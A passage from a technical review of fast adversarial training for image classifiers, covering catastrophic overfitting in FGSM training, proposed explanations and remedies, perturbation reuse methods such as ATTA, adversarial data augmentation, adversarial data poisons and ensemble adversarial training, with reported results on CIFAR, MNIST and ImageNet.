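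FGSM moves the input by the full 0.5 and lowers its loss to 0.90, so the model would train on an easier example than the original. PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches the loss peak after two steps and stays there because the slope is zero.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, estimate the position of the peak without computing the Hessian. If g′ is the gradient after a step of size α, the best step size is

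α / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁)

In the example, g is 0.8 and g′ after the full step is −1.2, so the formula gives 0.5/(1 + 1.5) = 0.2. The backward pass for the weight update can also provide g′ with almost no extra computation, since it already runs on the altered input.

### How training can make the step harmless

Training on FGSM inputs can lower the loss in two ways. The network can become less sensitive to perturbations throughout the budget, which is the aim. Or its loss surface can curve so that the loss on the FGSM input is far below the maximum within the budget. This is another form of gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points towards the harmful perturbations, even if it is not small. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) calls this outcome a "degenerate global minimum". The idea comes from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which found that the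 loss of adversarially trained networks curves sharply around data points on both ImageNet and MNIST.

*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD does early in training, but that a large gap opens later. Accuracy under PGD can collapse suddenly, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a budget of 8/255, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss for roughly the first 23 passes through the data (epochs). Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

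A collapsed network is robust to the step it trained on, but often not to shorter ones. Teymourian and colleagues trained a network at 8/255, then tested it against FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) also finds that small perturbations do more damage than large ones after the collapse, and suggests that a new decision boundary forms around the perturbed points. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) plots such a distorted boundary for an FGSM-trained network. In terms of the one-dimensional example, the loss peaks close to the original input and dips at the end of the training step.

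Lin calls an input an "abnormal adversarial example" if its loss falls when the attack moves it. According to Lin, training on these examples bends the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. A penalty that suppressed them prevented the collapse.

### Random starts and shorter steps

Researchers had long dismissed FGSM training as ineffective, but Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived it in *Fast is better than free* because it takes little compute. They had noticed that the "free" algorithm of Shafahi and colleagues, which starts each search from an earlier perturbation, produced robust networks despite its full-size steps. They therefore tried several starting points for FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and tested the networks with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

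| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Original image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Each full run took about 12 minutes. PGD-7 training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%. Wong and colleagues showed that the robustness from random starts was not just an effect of masked gradients. On small MNIST networks, they used exact verification, which proves for each image whether any harmful perturbation exists. At a budget of 0.1, 96.8% of images were safe after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

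Wong and colleagues, who named catastrophic overfitting, attributed it to a lack of variety in the training perturbations. FGSM from the original image changes each pixel by −ε, 0 or ε, so the network might become robust only to changes of those sizes. Consistent with this, PGD tended to find perturbations in the interior of the budget when attacking a collapsed network, but near the edge when attacking a healthy one.

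Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running ten-step PGD training but moving every final perturbation to a corner of the budget, where FGSM perturbations also lie. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Variety was therefore unnecessary as long as the attack found a corner with a high loss.

Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. After a uniformly random start, a step of size α and clipping, the average squared change per pixel is

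ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

For the step of 1.25ε that Wong and colleagues recommend, the formula gives 0.79ε², equivalent to moving every pixel by about 7/255 instead of 8/255. The linear approximation is more accurate for this shorter perturbation because the second-order error grows with the square of the perturbation. With early stopping, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.35% robust accuracy, close to the 45.60% with random starts and well above the 36.35% with the full step. When α is 2ε, the formula gives ε², so the random start no longer shortens the perturbation, which is consistent with the collapse of the 16/255 run in the table.

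Random starts raised the largest budget that avoided collapse from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy at 10/255 was 0%. Free training and PGD-2 also collapsed, at somewhat larger budgets, so taking a second step does not fully prevent collapse either.

### Aligning gradients within the budget

Andriushchenko and Flammarion use gradient alignment to measure how linear the loss is. This is the cosine between the input gradient at a training image and the input gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget around that image, averaged over images. It is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. In their ResNet-18, gradient alignment started at 0.85, which helps explain why FGSM works early in training. At the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

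They reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small amounts of noise, and its weights had grown much larger than the others'. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a single filter responsible for the collapse in deeper networks.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the cosine to the training loss. This penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, unlike the penalties on its size. FGSM training with GradAlign avoided collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but took about three times as long as FGSM alone because it needs double backpropagation. Later tests have been less favourable. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports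 that GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at 16/255.

Teymourian and colleagues instead adapt the step size to the curvature. Their method, SORA, uses a variant of the formula above to set the step size for the next batch, then draws a random step between zero and that size for each colour value in the image. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical tissue images, SORA kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.42% for plain FGSM training. With a fixed step size, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. On CIFAR-10 the formula gave the largest permitted step almost throughout training, which suggests that the loss there was close to linear and that CIFAR-10 is an easy test for such methods.

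You and Lee kept the attack unchanged and replaced the training loss with a quadratic upper bound on that loss. This improved the robustness of several fast methods and smoothed their loss surfaces.

### A collapse within 100 batches

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studies the weights instead of the attack. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using plain FGSM with a budget of 8/255. Every 100 batches, Pan saved the current weights and their exponential moving average, which many training programs already keep, with a decay of 0.9995 per update.

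Training collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in three runs. Two consecutive checkpoints of the current weights differed as follows:

| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training step and a PGD direction | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout, and their cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. It is not surprising that they survived the event itself, because the last 100 updates make up only about 5% of such an average, so longer records are more informative. In 11 collapses on CIFAR-10 from a published benchmark, the averaged network collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current network in four cases and never collapsed in the other seven. On CIFAR-100, it eventually collapsed in all nine cases that Pan could recover.

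For 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. The training objective stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path. On the six paths from after the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its robustness, mostly in the second half of the path, and the collapsed end did not have a lower training loss.

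If the objective is nearly flat along this direction, its gradient hardly pushes the weights back. Pan concludes that training noise makes the weights drift away from the robust region and that nothing in the loss corrects them. However, the objective may be less flat than it appears, because Pan's training protocol uses strong label smoothing, which spreads part of each label over the wrong classes. With a setting of 0.4 and ten classes, the cross-entropy cannot fall below about 1.44. If the measured objective includes this smoothing, 7.5% of its level may be a substantial share of the loss that training could still remove.

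The collapse was also less uniform than it appears from the overall accuracy. About 16% of the previously robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did. Images with a small margin between the correct class and the nearest competing class lost it first, and the order was similar in a separately trained network.

### Resetting to the averaged weights

Pan's algorithm therefore measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. If accuracy has fallen more than 8 percentage points below its best value, the algorithm replaces the current weights with the averaged ones and continues training. It allows at most five resets, at least three epochs apart.

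The threshold comes from the training records. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while in the first bad epoch of every observed collapse it fell by at least 9.6 points. A reset that comes even one epoch late can be useless. In one run, a threshold of 8 points gave a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the average was already contaminated, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

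Pan combines the reset with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Without the reset, this method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs and averaged 29.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the reset, none of the four runs collapsed and the average was 50.45%, compared with 50.49% for multi-step training with averaged weights. A run took 1.05 hours, about half as long as PGD training. The combined method also beat the multi-step reference on CIFAR-100 (27.15% against 26.90%) and Tiny-ImageNet (20.47% against 19.77%), but the algorithm never reset the weights in those runs, so the gains came from the underlying single-step method.

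Control experiments suggest that the averaged weights themselves cause the recovery. Resetting the weights at a fixed epoch, without any detection, gave 49.99% in the run that would otherwise have collapsed. Changing the loss at the moment of detection instead of resetting the weights gave 7.05%. Continuously pulling the weights towards their average worked in four of five runs at a low strength but made training fail at a higher one. Pan calculates that four successful runs are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

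The reset does not fix plain FGSM training. Training with resets reached 38.34%, about the same as the averaged weights without resets, because the average itself drifts out of the robust region. Pan's argument depends on the drift having no consistent direction, and Pan attributes this failure to a persistent bias in the drift of plain FGSM.

### A trigger in the perturbations

Zhao and colleagues compare catastrophic overfitting with a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a small pattern in the training images so that the network later responds to the pattern instead of the rest of the picture. An FGSM perturbation depends on the true label, so it can contain information about that label. A network that learns to use this information can classify the perturbed image correctly without becoming robust.

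To test for a trigger, they kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and added a training term that pushed new perturbations away from their class's average. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, random-start FGSM training then finished with 21.00% accuracy under PGD-50 instead of 0.00%. Collapsed networks also contained weights far from the average for their layer. A penalty on these outliers prevented collapse in all three runs, whereas an ordinary penalty on the squared weights did not. An epoch of training on clean images, a standard treatment for backdoors, repaired collapsed networks, but the collapse tended to return.

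They also found that, after the collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, so a class-specific trigger can be only a small part of them. The term that pushed perturbations away from their class average may have worked by changing the loss surface, in which case its success would not show that a trigger caused the collapse.

### What separates the explanations

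The timing suggests that local non-linearity is the immediate cause of the collapse. Pan measured every 50 batches and found that the cosine between the training step and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. Teymourian and colleagues likewise saw gradients become misaligned about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. Any explanation of the collapse has to include this non-linearity, but the non-linearity does not explain why the weights moved to a region where it occurs.

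Drift and triggers are competing answers to that question. If the network were acquiring a useful trigger, its loss on FGSM inputs should fall, but Pan found no lower loss at the collapsed weights. This supports drift, subject to the doubt about label smoothing. But Teymourian and colleagues note that FGSM accuracy after a collapse sometimes exceeds clean accuracy. Undirected drift does not explain this, whereas a trigger does, and so does a decision boundary that has grown around the perturbed points. The failure of the reset for plain FGSM also suggests a systematic pull towards collapse.

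Accounts also differ on where the damage lies in the network. Pan took the 20% of weight blocks that had changed most and restored them to their state before the collapse. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network. This is evidence against a small, separate pathway for the trigger, although outlying weights scattered through every layer could still form one.

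*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes that a collapsing network forgets features that several classes share. Lin describes "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that let the network bypass real robustness, and disrupts them by perturbing the weights during training. It is harder to judge whether forgetting shared features causes the collapse, because the measurements compare networks before and after it, and a network that has become non-robust for any reason might lose those features.

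There is strong evidence that the loss becomes highly non-linear. The reason is unsettled, and it may differ between plain FGSM training and methods that also train the model to give similar outputs on clean and perturbed inputs.

### When updated inputs stop being hard

After a collapse, the training loop still runs the same code, but the gradient step no longer raises the loss much. Two of the conditions for equivalence therefore fail. The input steps do not reliably make the input harder, and the search does not come near the highest loss within the budget, so the updated inputs are neither adversarial examples nor hard inputs.

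Pan describes the result as training on effectively clean data, and the finished networks' accuracies support this. The two runs that collapsed without the reset ended with clean accuracies of 92.58% and 92.37%, while the four runs with the reset ended between 79% and 81%. The collapsed networks scored about 7.5% under AutoAttack.

Collapsed networks do not always resemble cleanly trained ones so closely. One of Zhao and colleagues' collapsed CIFAR-100 networks had no robustness left to PGD, but it was more accurate on altered images like those it had trained on than on clean ones. It classified 39.40% of clean images correctly, compared with 52.36% of images with random starting noise and 47.41% of FGSM images.

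### Detecting a collapse

The training loss and FGSM accuracy are poor measures of robustness, since FGSM accuracy rises when robustness disappears. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training if accuracy under that attack suddenly fell. Stopping early recovered some of the robustness lost in the failed runs in their table.

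However, a weak multi-step attack can fail to reveal a loss of robustness. In Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 was 86% and rising, even though ten-step PGD showed that the network was no longer robust. According to Pan, a short search stalls on the nearly flat loss of a very confident network, while a longer one can still reach the decision boundary.

Zhao and colleagues' results for two CIFAR-10 networks show how much the choice of attack matters. Both networks were trained with a single-step method that starts from an average of earlier perturbations, and the perturbation budget was 16/255. The stable network was also trained with the term that discourages class-specific perturbations.

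| Test | Collapsed network | Stable network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.07% | 59.69% |
| FGSM | 80.03% | 42.02% |
| PGD-10 | 11.40% | 37.25% |
| PGD-50 | 3.74% | 30.99% |
| AutoAttack | 0.08% | 22.19% |

Someone who tested only with FGSM would choose the collapsed network.

Comparing gradient directions can warn of the collapse earlier than measuring accuracy. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient that produced the perturbation with the gradient at the perturbed input. Training already computes almost everything this comparison needs, so a developer can make it at every batch. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the length of the perturbation from a Frank–Wolfe attack, which averages the corners that successive gradients point to. When those gradients disagree, the corners partly cancel and the perturbation is short. The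 perturbation's length after two steps revealed the collapse, even though the attack fooled the network on only 16% of images.

How often a developer checks also matters. Pan found that none of the epoch-level statistics gave a consistent warning, because the whole decline could happen within one epoch. In one failed run, even PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images (59.2%) and the direction cosine (0.854) looked normal to the end, while PGD-50 accuracy on the test images had fallen to 25.6%.

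## Inputs made for an earlier version of the network

PGD training discards each perturbation after one weight update and starts again from the original image the next time it uses that image. Keeping the perturbed images saves computation, but it can break two of the conditions for equivalence: that the search runs again for the current weights, and that the perturbation budget stays centred on the original image.

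Several methods deliberately keep their updated inputs. ATTA, a method by Zheng and colleagues, saves each image's perturbation from one epoch to the next. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) adds updated inputs to the training set and later updates some of them again. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) updates every input once, against an already trained network, and trains a new network on the results. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* takes some of its examples from other networks that never change. Free adversarial training starts each batch from the previous batch's perturbations, as Teymourian and colleagues note.

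| Method | Network used to make the perturbation | Limit measured from | Clean inputs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-K | Current | Original input | No |
| Free | One weight update old | Original input | Only at the very start |
| ATTA | Earlier epochs, then the current network | Original input | No |
| Volpi and colleagues | Earlier rounds | Input being updated | Yes |
| Fowl and colleagues | Separate and fixed | Original input | No |
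| Ensemble | Current, or one of several fixed networks | Original input | Yes |

### Carrying perturbations across epochs

Zheng and colleagues first measured how quickly adversarial examples lose their effect as a network trains. They adversarially trained a network, saved copies from the three preceding epochs, and tested examples made on each copy against the final network. They compared the number of misclassified examples and the loss on the two networks as ratios, where 1 means the examples work equally well on both. The ratios were above 0.93 for all three copies on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Examples from networks trained in the same way with different random seeds transferred less well.

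A search can start from the last epoch's perturbation and add to it. On MNIST, taking one step per epoch for 40 epochs reached the same loss as taking 35 steps at once from the original image. On CIFAR-10, 10 epochs matched 12 steps. The total number of steps is similar either way, so a step computed on a slightly older network seems to raise the loss about as much as one computed on the current network. Each epoch takes less computation because the search is spread over many visits to the same image.

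On each visit to an image, ATTA does the following:

1. It loads the original image and the saved, perturbed version.
2. It applies the same random crop and flip to both.
3. It takes one or more gradient steps from the perturbed version, using the current weights, and projects the result back into the budget around the original.
4. It updates the weights on the result.
5. It reverses the crop and flip and saves the perturbed image for the next epoch.

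Because the projection in step 3 is always centred on the original, the image cannot drift, however many epochs its perturbation accumulates over.

Steps 2 and 5 are necessary because a perturbation only works in the right place. Data augmentation shifts or mirrors each image at random, so a perturbation made for one version does not line up with the next. ATTA stores the perturbation on a padded copy of the image, which has room for every possible crop. Zheng and colleagues tested this with one step per epoch on CIFAR-10:

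| Data augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.53% | 41.64% |
| Used, but not reversed | 91.65% | 42.55% |
| Used and reversed | 85.71% | 50.96% |

The high clean accuracy in the middle row suggests that the misaligned perturbations were weak, which made training more like ordinary training.

Early in training, the weights change too quickly for old perturbations to be much use. ATTA therefore discards all its perturbations every 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and starts again from small random ones, though it never does this on MNIST.

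Carrying perturbations over between epochs also works better if the search uses a fixed target. TRADES normally measures a perturbation against the network's output on the clean image, and that output changes every epoch. When Zheng and colleagues instead searched for perturbations with a high loss on the true label, which never changes, accuracy under the PGD-20 attack rose from 52.08% to 54.50%.

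### Where the speed-up comes from

The number after ATTA in the table below is the number of input steps per weight update, as with PGD-K. The tests used 40 PGD steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD-1 | 15.82% | 226 seconds |
| MNIST | PGD-40 | 96.21% | 3,933 seconds |
| MNIST | ATTA-1 | 96.31% | 297 seconds |
| MNIST | ATTA-40 | 97.28% | 4,650 seconds |
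| CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 47.07% | 2,027 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | ATTA-1 | 50.96% | 134 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | ATTA-10 | 54.33% | 690 minutes |

Zheng and colleagues report that ATTA is 12.2 times faster on MNIST and 14.1 times faster on CIFAR-10. The training times in the table differ by slightly larger factors, 13.2 and 15.1.

On MNIST, the speed-up comes from taking fewer steps, since ATTA-40 was no faster than PGD-40. On CIFAR-10, ATTA-10 took a third as long as PGD-10, although both used ten steps per update. This part of the gain probably comes from a shorter training schedule, since the ATTA networks trained for 40 epochs while the PGD networks used the settings recommended for that method. Cutting the steps from ten to one accounts for the remaining factor of about five. Zheng and colleagues suggest that stronger perturbations help the network converge sooner, which could justify the shorter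 schedule, but confirming this would require a comparison with PGD-10 trained for 40 epochs.

A stronger attack also narrows ATTA's lead in robustness. Under 100 PGD steps, the ATTA-1 network was 48.18% accurate on CIFAR-10 and the PGD-10 network was 46.77% accurate. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, two-step ATTA matched free adversarial training under the same attack (43.51% and 43.40%) and took 97 hours on one GPU.

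Reused perturbations are still competitive. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast methods using the same network design, training schedule and data. One of them, FGSM-PGI, starts its single step from gradient information accumulated over earlier iterations. Another, FGSM-UAP, starts from universal perturbations, each of which works on many images. The results on CIFAR-10 included the following:

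| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 1,902 seconds | 1.39 GB |
| Free | 44.34% | 1,979 seconds | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-UAP | 49.44% | 2,552 seconds | 1.40 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 seconds | 2.54 GB |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 7,027 seconds | 1.39 GB |

FGSM-PGI came within 0.6 percentage points of multi-step training in 38% of the time, but it needed almost twice the memory. Storing one perturbation for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes about 0.6 GB at the usual numerical precision, and this grows with the number and size of the images. NuAT, a single-step method that penalises inconsistent outputs around each image, achieved a similar result without reusing perturbations, reaching 50.10%.

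### Adding updated inputs to the training set

Volpi and colleagues want a network trained on one kind of image to work on other kinds, rather than to resist tiny perturbations. For example, a digit classifier trained on handwriting should also read house numbers, which differ from handwritten digits by far more than a small limit on pixel changes would allow.

Their search puts a price on distance, as in the method of Sinha and colleagues, but it compares learned features instead of pixels. Write z(x) for the output of the network's last hidden layer. Starting from an input x, the search looks for the x′ that maximises

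L(θ, x′, y) − (γ/2)‖z(x′) − z(x)‖₂²

Two images can have similar features but very different pixels. Volpi and colleagues give the example of adding colour to a grey image. To first order, the search adds a squared-gradient penalty to the loss, with the gradient taken with respect to the features.

Training runs in rounds, and in the digit experiments each round starts with 100 ordinary weight updates. The algorithm then takes 15 gradient steps on each of 10,000 inputs and adds the results to the training set with their labels unchanged. After the last round, the network continues training on the whole set, but the algorithm generates no more inputs. With three rounds, all the generated inputs are made within the first 300 weight updates, and the network trains on them long after the weights used to make them have changed.

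### How far an input can drift

In the equation that defines this method, each round measures distance from the previous round's version of the input. Let x₀ be the original and r the longest move in any round. By the triangle inequality, the total distance after k rounds is at most the sum of the separate moves:

‖x_k − x₀‖ ≤ ‖x₁ − x₀‖ + … + ‖x_k − x_{k−1}‖ ≤ k · r

The total distance reaches k · r if all k moves have length r and point in the same direction. Re-anchoring also reduces the penalty for distance. A single move of length d incurs a penalty of γd²/2, but k moves of length d/k incur only γd²/(2k) in total. Covering the distance in k rounds therefore has the same effect as dividing γ by k.

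The logistic regression model from earlier shows how quickly this can accumulate. The weights are again (2, −1), the input starts at (1, 1), and γ is 4. Distance between inputs is Euclidean, and the weights stay fixed between rounds.

| Rounds | Input | Distance from original | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.313 |
| 1 | (0.816, 1.092) | 0.206 | 0.540 | 0.459 |
| 2 | (0.550, 1.225) | 0.503 | −0.124 | 0.757 |
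| 3 | (0.180, 1.410) | 0.917 | −1.050 | 1.350 |

If every search measured distance from (1, 1), the input would stop at the first round's position. With re-anchoring, it crosses the decision boundary in the second round, and each move is longer than the last. Training between rounds would normally slow this drift by reducing the loss on the new inputs. If the input drifts far enough, its original label may no longer be right.

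For a deep network, the triangle inequality applies only when every move is measured with the same version of the network. The network's features change during training, so a distance of 1 in the first round may not mean the same as a distance of 1 in the third.

The algorithm that Volpi and colleagues print differs from their equation. Instead of updating the latest version of every input, it draws inputs at random from the growing training set and measures distance from whatever it draws. Some of these are originals, so the chains of updates are shorter on average. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness*, extend the method under the name ME-ADA. Their equation re-anchors in the same way, but their algorithm updates every input in the collection in each round, so the collection doubles in size. Starting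 from 10,000 images, three rounds would give the following training sets, with averages for the random draws:

| Rule | Originals | Updated once | Updated twice | Updated three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithm of Volpi and colleagues | 10,000 | 18,333 | 10,000 | 1,667 |
| ME-ADA algorithm | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

A quarter of the training set therefore goes through all three updates under the equation, compared with about 4% under the random draws.

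### Results on new kinds of images

Volpi and colleagues trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other collections. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs, MNIST-M places MNIST digits on colourful backgrounds, SYN contains computer-generated digits, and USPS contains handwritten digits from postal codes. With γ = 1, accuracy was as follows:

| Training | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS |
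|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3% | 54.8% | 40.6% | 78.9% |
| 1 round | 28.4% | 55.7% | 41.8% | 77.8% |
| 2 rounds | 30.6% | 57.9% | 43.1% | 77.2% |
| 3 rounds | 31.4% | 57.1% | 42.6% | 77.4% |
| 4 rounds | 33.5% | 58.4% | 44.1% | 76.8% |

Accuracy generally improved with more rounds on the three collections least like MNIST, but fell slightly on USPS. Volpi and colleagues explain that USPS is very similar to MNIST, whereas their method prepares the network for images that differ more from those it was trained on. USPS accuracy was below the ordinary network's for all 44 combinations of γ and number of rounds that they tried. Zhao, Liu and colleagues reran the method and found no loss, with 80.40% on USPS compared with 79.92% for ordinary training. The loss may therefore depend on details of the training.

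The weight γ on the distance penalty made surprisingly little difference. As γ varied from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁴, accuracy on SVHN after four rounds stayed between 30.4% and 34.6%. At the lowest γ, moving the inputs was hardly penalized, so the limit of 15 gradient steps per round probably did more than the penalty to keep them close.

Volpi and colleagues also tested networks that label every pixel of a simulated street scene. They scored the overlap between predicted and true regions, with 100 as a perfect score. For networks trained on a highway at night and tested in a city under five conditions, one round of updating inputs raised the average score from 11.7 to 20.5. But the method lowered the score on nine of ten test sets for networks trained on the city in spring.

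### Searching for uncertainty as well as loss

Zhao, Liu and colleagues add the entropy of the network's prediction to the quantity that the search maximises. If pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, the entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is highest when the network assigns every class the same probability, whereas the cross-entropy loss keeps rising as the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer. With two classes and an entropy weight of 10, the value used in the digit experiments, a gradual search that starts from a correct answer and ignores the penalty on distance would stop when the probability of the correct class fell to about 0.44. The entropy term therefore favours ambiguous images over confident mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues derive the term from information theory, where it gives a lower bound on how much information the network's features carry about the input.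 They argue that inputs the network cannot easily compress represent larger departures from the training data.

After three rounds on the same digit task, ME-ADA reached 42.00% accuracy on SVHN, compared with 35.70% for the earlier method, which lacks the entropy term, and 31.95% for ordinary training. Its accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher than the earlier method's on MNIST-M and 2.6 points higher on SYN, but 1.3 points lower on USPS.

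Zhao, Liu and colleagues then trained four network designs on CIFAR and tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The average accuracies were as follows:

| Training | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.0% | 44.4% |
| Adversarial training | 72.8% | 44.8% |
| Method of Volpi and colleagues | 75.1% | 48.6% |
| ME-ADA | 80.5% | 52.3% |

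For one of the networks, ME-ADA improved accuracy by about 25 percentage points on glass blur and several kinds of noise, but slightly reduced it on fog, brightness and contrast. Adversarial training brought only a modest gain, which shows that a network can resist the worst small perturbation without becoming much more accurate on images with ordinary damage. The experiments don't include gradient attacks on the ME-ADA networks, so they don't show whether those networks also resist such perturbations.

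### Training only on inputs made for a fixed network

Fowl and colleagues perturbed images to make them useless as training data. They describe a social media company that wants to publish its users' photographs while preventing others from training networks on them. The ideal perturbations would maximise the test error of any future network trained on the perturbed images, but finding them would require backpropagating through a whole training run. Fowl and colleagues instead trained one network on clean CIFAR-10 images, fixed its weights, and used 250 PGD steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255 to raise its loss on every training image. They left the labels unchanged.

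A new network trained on these images was 99.99% accurate on them, but only 6.25% accurate on clean test images. This is worse than the 10% expected from random guessing. The network also failed on the clean versions of its own training images, with 6.16% accuracy. Results for ResNet-18 networks trained on several versions of the data were as follows:

| Training images | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
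| Clean | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| FGSM | 76.35% |
| 50 PGD steps | 16.53% |
| 250 PGD steps | 6.25% |
| 250 PGD steps, relabelled with the fixed network's wrong answers | 78.98% |
| PGD on an adversarially trained network | 81.79% |

More search steps made the data worse for training, whereas in adversarial training they usually make the network more robust. The relabelling result suggests why. A perturbation that makes the fixed network mistake a dog for a cat adds faint features that the network associates with cats. If the label still says "dog", the new network learns that these features mean "dog", so it classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues confirmed this by pushing every image in a class towards the same wrong class, after which the new network confused the same pairs of classes on clean images.

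A single faint feature shows why adversarial training does not have this effect. Suppose it is 0.1 in class A and −0.1 in class B. A network trained on clean data gives it a positive weight, so an attack with a budget of 0.25 moves it to −0.15 in class A and 0.15 in class B. If these values stay fixed, instead of being recomputed as the network changes, the feature still predicts the label perfectly, but with the opposite sign. A new network trained on them gives the feature a negative weight, which is wrong for clean images. In a photograph, thousands of such features can together outweigh the ones a person would see.

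Adversarial training would search again after the weight became negative. The new attack would move the feature to 0.35 in class A, where a negative weight gives the wrong answer. Since the attack can defeat either sign, the best weight is zero, and the network learns to ignore the feature. Repeating the search makes the network less sensitive. Without it, the network just learns the perturbation as another pattern. ATTA reuses old perturbations safely because it still takes at least one step against the current weights each time it visits an example.

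The same example accounts for three other results. A robust network ignores the faint feature, so reversing that feature doesn't help an attack on it, and the resulting images do little harm. Adversarial training on the altered images also works fairly well, giving 83.01% clean accuracy, because a budget of 0.25 around −0.15 includes positive values and the network again learns to ignore the feature. Random noise and other common forms of data augmentation left accuracy below 16%.

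Mixing in clean images also removes most of the harm, because the feature is not reversed in them. When 10% of the training images were clean, accuracy was 85.34%, compared with 82.30% from training on that clean tenth alone. When half were clean, accuracy was 92.20%, compared with 92.48% from the clean half alone. The altered images were almost useless as extra training data, but they no longer ruined training. Volpi and colleagues also keep the originals in their training set, which probably helps explain why their fixed, outdated inputs do not ruin training.

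### Borrowing examples from other networks

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* uses fixed networks to prevent gradient masking in single-step training. The network being trained can distort its own gradient, but it can't distort examples made with another network. For each batch, the method randomly picks either the current network or one of several fixed ones to generate the adversarial examples. Half of every batch stays clean, so the damage that Fowl and colleagues found does not arise. The fixed networks' gradients can also be computed in advance, so each batch would need less computation than in ordinary adversarial training.

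The experiments used ImageNet, a budget of 16/256 and a single step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The table gives error rates for the Inception v3 design. The last column gives the highest error rate from any of 20 attacks generated using other networks that had not been used to make training examples.

| Training | Clean error | One-step attack on itself | Worst transferred attack |
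|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Single-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| With two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| With three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

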